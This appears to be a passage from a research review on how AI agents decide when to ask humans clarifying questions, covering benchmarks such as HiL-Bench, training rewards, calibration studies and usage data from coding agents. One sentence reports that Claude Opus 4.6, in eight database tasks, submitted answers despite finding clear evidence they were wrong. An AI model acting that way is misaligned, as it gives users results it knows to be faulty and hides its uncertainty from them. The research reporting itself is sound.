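- **Missing information (42%).** A query asks about "quick pit stops" without saying how quick.
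- **Ambiguous requests (36%).** A query asks for "countries in the Middle East", a list that varies with who draws it up.
- **Contradictory information (22%).** A query asks about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

The agent can't guess the answers, and it usually discovers a gap only after it has begun to explore the code or the database. It can then use a tool called ask_human, which sends its question to another language model. That model compares the question with a list of the gaps and returns either a prepared answer or the words "irrelevant question".

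The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, combines precision and recall in the same way as the F1 score for blind spots. Precision is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves. An agent that resolved four out of five gaps by asking 50 questions would have a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, giving it an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

In the table, a model "solved" a task if at least one of three attempts was correct.

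| Model | Solved, told everything | Solved, had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software repairs** | | | | | |
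| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Even in the best result, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on database queries fell from 90.7% to 39.3%. Part of the fall comes from the rule that an agent must resolve every gap to solve a task, so a moderate rate of missed questions causes a high rate of failed tasks. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in only 14% of attempts. With three attempts, it would succeed at least once 36% of the time, close to Opus's 39.3%.

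The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, too few to resolve four gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6, but only about a third were on target. The researchers classed 20 of Opus's failures on database tasks as pursuing the wrong goal or making something up. In eight of these, Opus found clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it anyway instead of asking.

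All four models resolved fewer than 40% of the gaps in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about ordinary engineering practice that they always have a plausible guess. This is similar to the car driving past an ambulance because driving on is normally right.

In one test, researchers gave Opus the database requests and the ask_human tool but no access to the databases, and its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell less for contradictory instructions than for the other gaps, because both conflicting statements often appear in the request itself. By contrast, conflicting labels for a large white vehicle come from different encounters, so an agent has to keep a record of past feedback to see the conflict.

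Every task in the benchmark has gaps, so it doesn't test whether an agent can leave people alone when its instructions are complete.

### Can training improve the questions?

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it earned up to 1 more point, in proportion to the share of gaps it had found.

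These rewards contain a break-even rule of their own. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one earns $0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55$ points. If the question has a probability $p$ of doing so, it is worth asking when

$$0.55\,p > 0.1\,(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.15.$$

The training therefore favours asking a question even if it is probably irrelevant. A developer whose users are less patient could raise the penalty.

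In the version of the paper on Scale's website, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues report scores from before and after training. On database tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% and the share of tasks solved from 11% to 24%. On software tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 4% to 21% and the share solved from 1% to 7%. Training on one type of task also helped with the other, though less. The researchers take this as evidence that the model learned a general skill, which is plausible. But they tested on only 30 tasks of each type, so a gain of 13 points is about four tasks. The training also needs a list of the real gaps to tell good questions from bad ones, and nobody has such a list for everyday work.

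### Have newer models caught up?

Newer models do far better on the same benchmark. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT 6 Astra had 65.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 38.3%. These scores are probably the share of tasks solved, since the top score matches 239 out of 300, but the measure is not labeled in the ranking.

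Opus 4.6 solved only 24% of all tasks in the paper, a lower share than in the ranking, so the test conditions have probably changed, and it is safer to compare scores within the ranking. The leader there solves about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6, and its score roughly equals the 80% that Opus 4.6 reached in the paper with complete instructions. Without scores for the newer models on complete instructions, it is hard to say how much having to ask still lowers their results.

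A test from November 2026 is less encouraging. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or scheduling staff. Some of the day's facts were known only to an operator, whom the models could question. Only some of these facts change the best plan. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. Only the first deadline changes the best routes, though the second sounds just as important.

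The researchers calculated how much each fact matters. Let $\ell_0(x)$ be the loss from plan $x$ if the fact does not hold and $\ell_1(x)$ the loss if it does, where 0 is the best possible plan and 1 is a plan that nobody could carry out. The cost of not knowing the fact is

$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell_0(x),\, \ell_1(x)\},$$

the loss from the safest plan in its worse case. If $\Delta = 0$, one plan is best either way and the question is not worth asking. In a task about blending sweets, for example, a higher price for glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best blend unchanged, so $\Delta$ is 0. A change in the price of maltose alters the blend, so the agent should ask about it.

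The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the plan, and 32% to 41% of the similar facts that didn't, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling which questions mattered. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts from the start. The test was harder than real work in one way, because the operator answered only questions about a specific object. Asking "Are there any other constraints?" revealed nothing, though a real dispatcher would probably answer that question.

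Real people also left out needed information more often than simulated ones did. Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary language model playing the same role. The researchers used these sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator for the main test. The ask_human tool instead returns a complete answer to every question it classifies as relevant, so results with it may overstate how much an agent gains by asking a person.

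### Do models know how often they are right?

An agent with complete instructions can still be wrong, so it needs some idea of how often it errs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose break-even rule appeared earlier, tested eight language models from four families on this. The models predicted recorded human decisions: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether raters called a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. A fifth set, on moral dilemmas, served as an extra check. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

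Most prompts included a hint with an accuracy figure, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers compared hints with different figures to estimate each model's *implicit threshold*, the accuracy at which it would hand off half of its cases. The threshold ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, whose fitted hand-off rates stayed above one half even at perfect accuracy.

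By the break-even rule, a threshold of 53% suits errors that are about twice as bad as a question. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%, which suits errors 11 times as bad. Neither threshold is wrong in itself, since nobody had told the models how bad an error was. But a company that replaced one model with the other could greatly change how often its agent asks without meaning to.

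The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed on cases. The inferred estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its average true accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it was up to 38 points too low (on loans) or 27 points too high (on toxic comments).

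Next, they told two models that a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, which makes 75% confidence the correct threshold for acting. The table shows how often each model then made the right choice between acting and asking.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cost information nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost information only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
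| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both a stated cost and extra reasoning, because it made little use of the cost without reasoning about it. GPT-5-mini benefited from either one alone. The runs with extra reasoning covered only 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so their figures are less certain.

Fine-tuning worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that converted the accuracy given in the hint to an error rate and multiplied it by the cost of an error. The trained model made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which it had not been trained on.

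However, the model depended on the accuracy figure in the hint. Without it, performance fell to about 84%, because the model made up a figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. Even 84% overstates the model's ability, since almost any figure leads to the right choice when errors matter very little or very much. When an error was four times as bad as a question, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned to apply the break-even rule but not to estimate $e$, its own chance of error. Blind-spot detection supplies that estimate, or at least an upper limit on it.

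### Does it matter when the answer arrives?

An agent that waits to ask can gather evidence, but it may build on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

To measure the effect of timing alone, the study removed the agent's ability to ask and supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the same model normally needed with complete instructions. It tested four models on 84 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks, with more than 6,000 runs in total. The table gives the success rates, counting the best of three attempts, for tasks missing the goal (what to deliver) or an input (which data to use).

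| Missing piece | Told at start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, short tool-use tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, software repairs | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, software repairs | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, an agent that learned the goal early did almost as well as one that had known it from the start, but most of the benefit of learning it was gone 30% of the way through the task. A wrong goal affects every later action, while a missing input affects only the steps that use it, and the agent can sometimes find it by exploring.

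The paper's results don't support the broad claim in its abstract that any answer after the halfway point leaves an agent worse off than if it had never asked. In the software repairs, an answer 90% of the way through was still much better than none. The clearest harm is the drop from 33% to 25% for late inputs in the tool-use tasks, but each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model. In the third benchmark, which simulates office work, agents failed so often even with complete instructions that timing made little difference.

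Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which three models could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that none of the models asks at the best time, but they identified that time largely from other kinds of work. These sessions used the office tasks, where the timing of an answer about the goal had no clear effect. Claude succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%) despite asking less, perhaps because it asked better questions or because the models differ in some other way.

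### How often do agents ask in everyday use?

Two large collections of real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, give different results. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic sees this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

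*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer questions than Anthropic did. Its data come from almost 18,000 sessions with several coding agents, which open-source developers had agreed to make public. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users also pushed back after about 46% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Baumann and colleagues call the difference from Anthropic's figures surprising. The developers were early adopters working on public projects, which may explain some of it. In both studies, language models did much of the classifying.

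Neither set of figures shows whether the agent asked at the right moments, because that would require knowing when it should have asked but didn't. Frequent pushback suggests that the agent missed chances to ask, though users may also push back on something that no question would have prevented.

Interruptions are also a doubtful substitute for "unacceptable" labels. In 32% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, 7% because the user already had enough help, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements. A blind-spot model that treated every interruption as an "unacceptable" label would learn partly from users' impatience and changes of mind.

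### Gaps in instructions and conflicts in past feedback

An agent could solve every task in HiL-Bench and still have blind spots. Suppose users often ask a coding agent to restart a test server. Nine times this is fine, but the tenth time a colleague is using the server for a demonstration, and the user objects. The request is clear each time, with nothing missing or contradictory. The agent could learn only from users' earlier reactions that restarting this server is sometimes a mistake.

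There seems to be no 2026 work that turns such conflicting reactions into an error probability and uses it to decide when a language-model agent should ask. Such work may well exist under another name, since the field is growing quickly and its terms vary widely. Several studies cover part of this method.

Pathak and Krishna first measured how often each language model correctly diagnosed a robot's failures, using 25 past cases of each type of failure. They then tested the model's decisions to act or ask for help on new cases. Their method is close to estimating error from conflicting feedback, but they had caused the failures themselves, so they knew the right diagnosis every time and had no conflicting labels to combine.

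Other agents learn from users' reactions but do not use them to set a threshold for asking. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model reads the user's reaction and scores the assistant's attempt from 0 (wrong) to 100 (exactly right), or marks the reaction as unclear. Some of the simulated users thank the assistant and then rephrase the same request, which a cruder system could record as approval. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026), the agent guesses what the user requires and adopts the guess only if repeated tests bring no feedback that contradicts it. On a film-recommendation task, it succeeded 73% of the time within 20 attempts, compared with at most 42% for simpler methods. The method treats a contradiction as a sign that the agent has misunderstood the user, whereas in a blind spot the agent may have understood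 both reactions correctly.

*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) addresses the decision to ask more directly. It trains a separate model to monitor a coding agent and either let it continue, redirect it, or pause it and ask the user for missing information or permission. The model learns when to pause from annotated coding sessions, not from an error rate estimated from users' conflicting reactions.

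Adapting blind-spot detection to language-model agents would also require grouping similar situations, as with camera images of a road, because two requests to a coding agent are almost never identical. For example, all restarts of a shared server could form one group.
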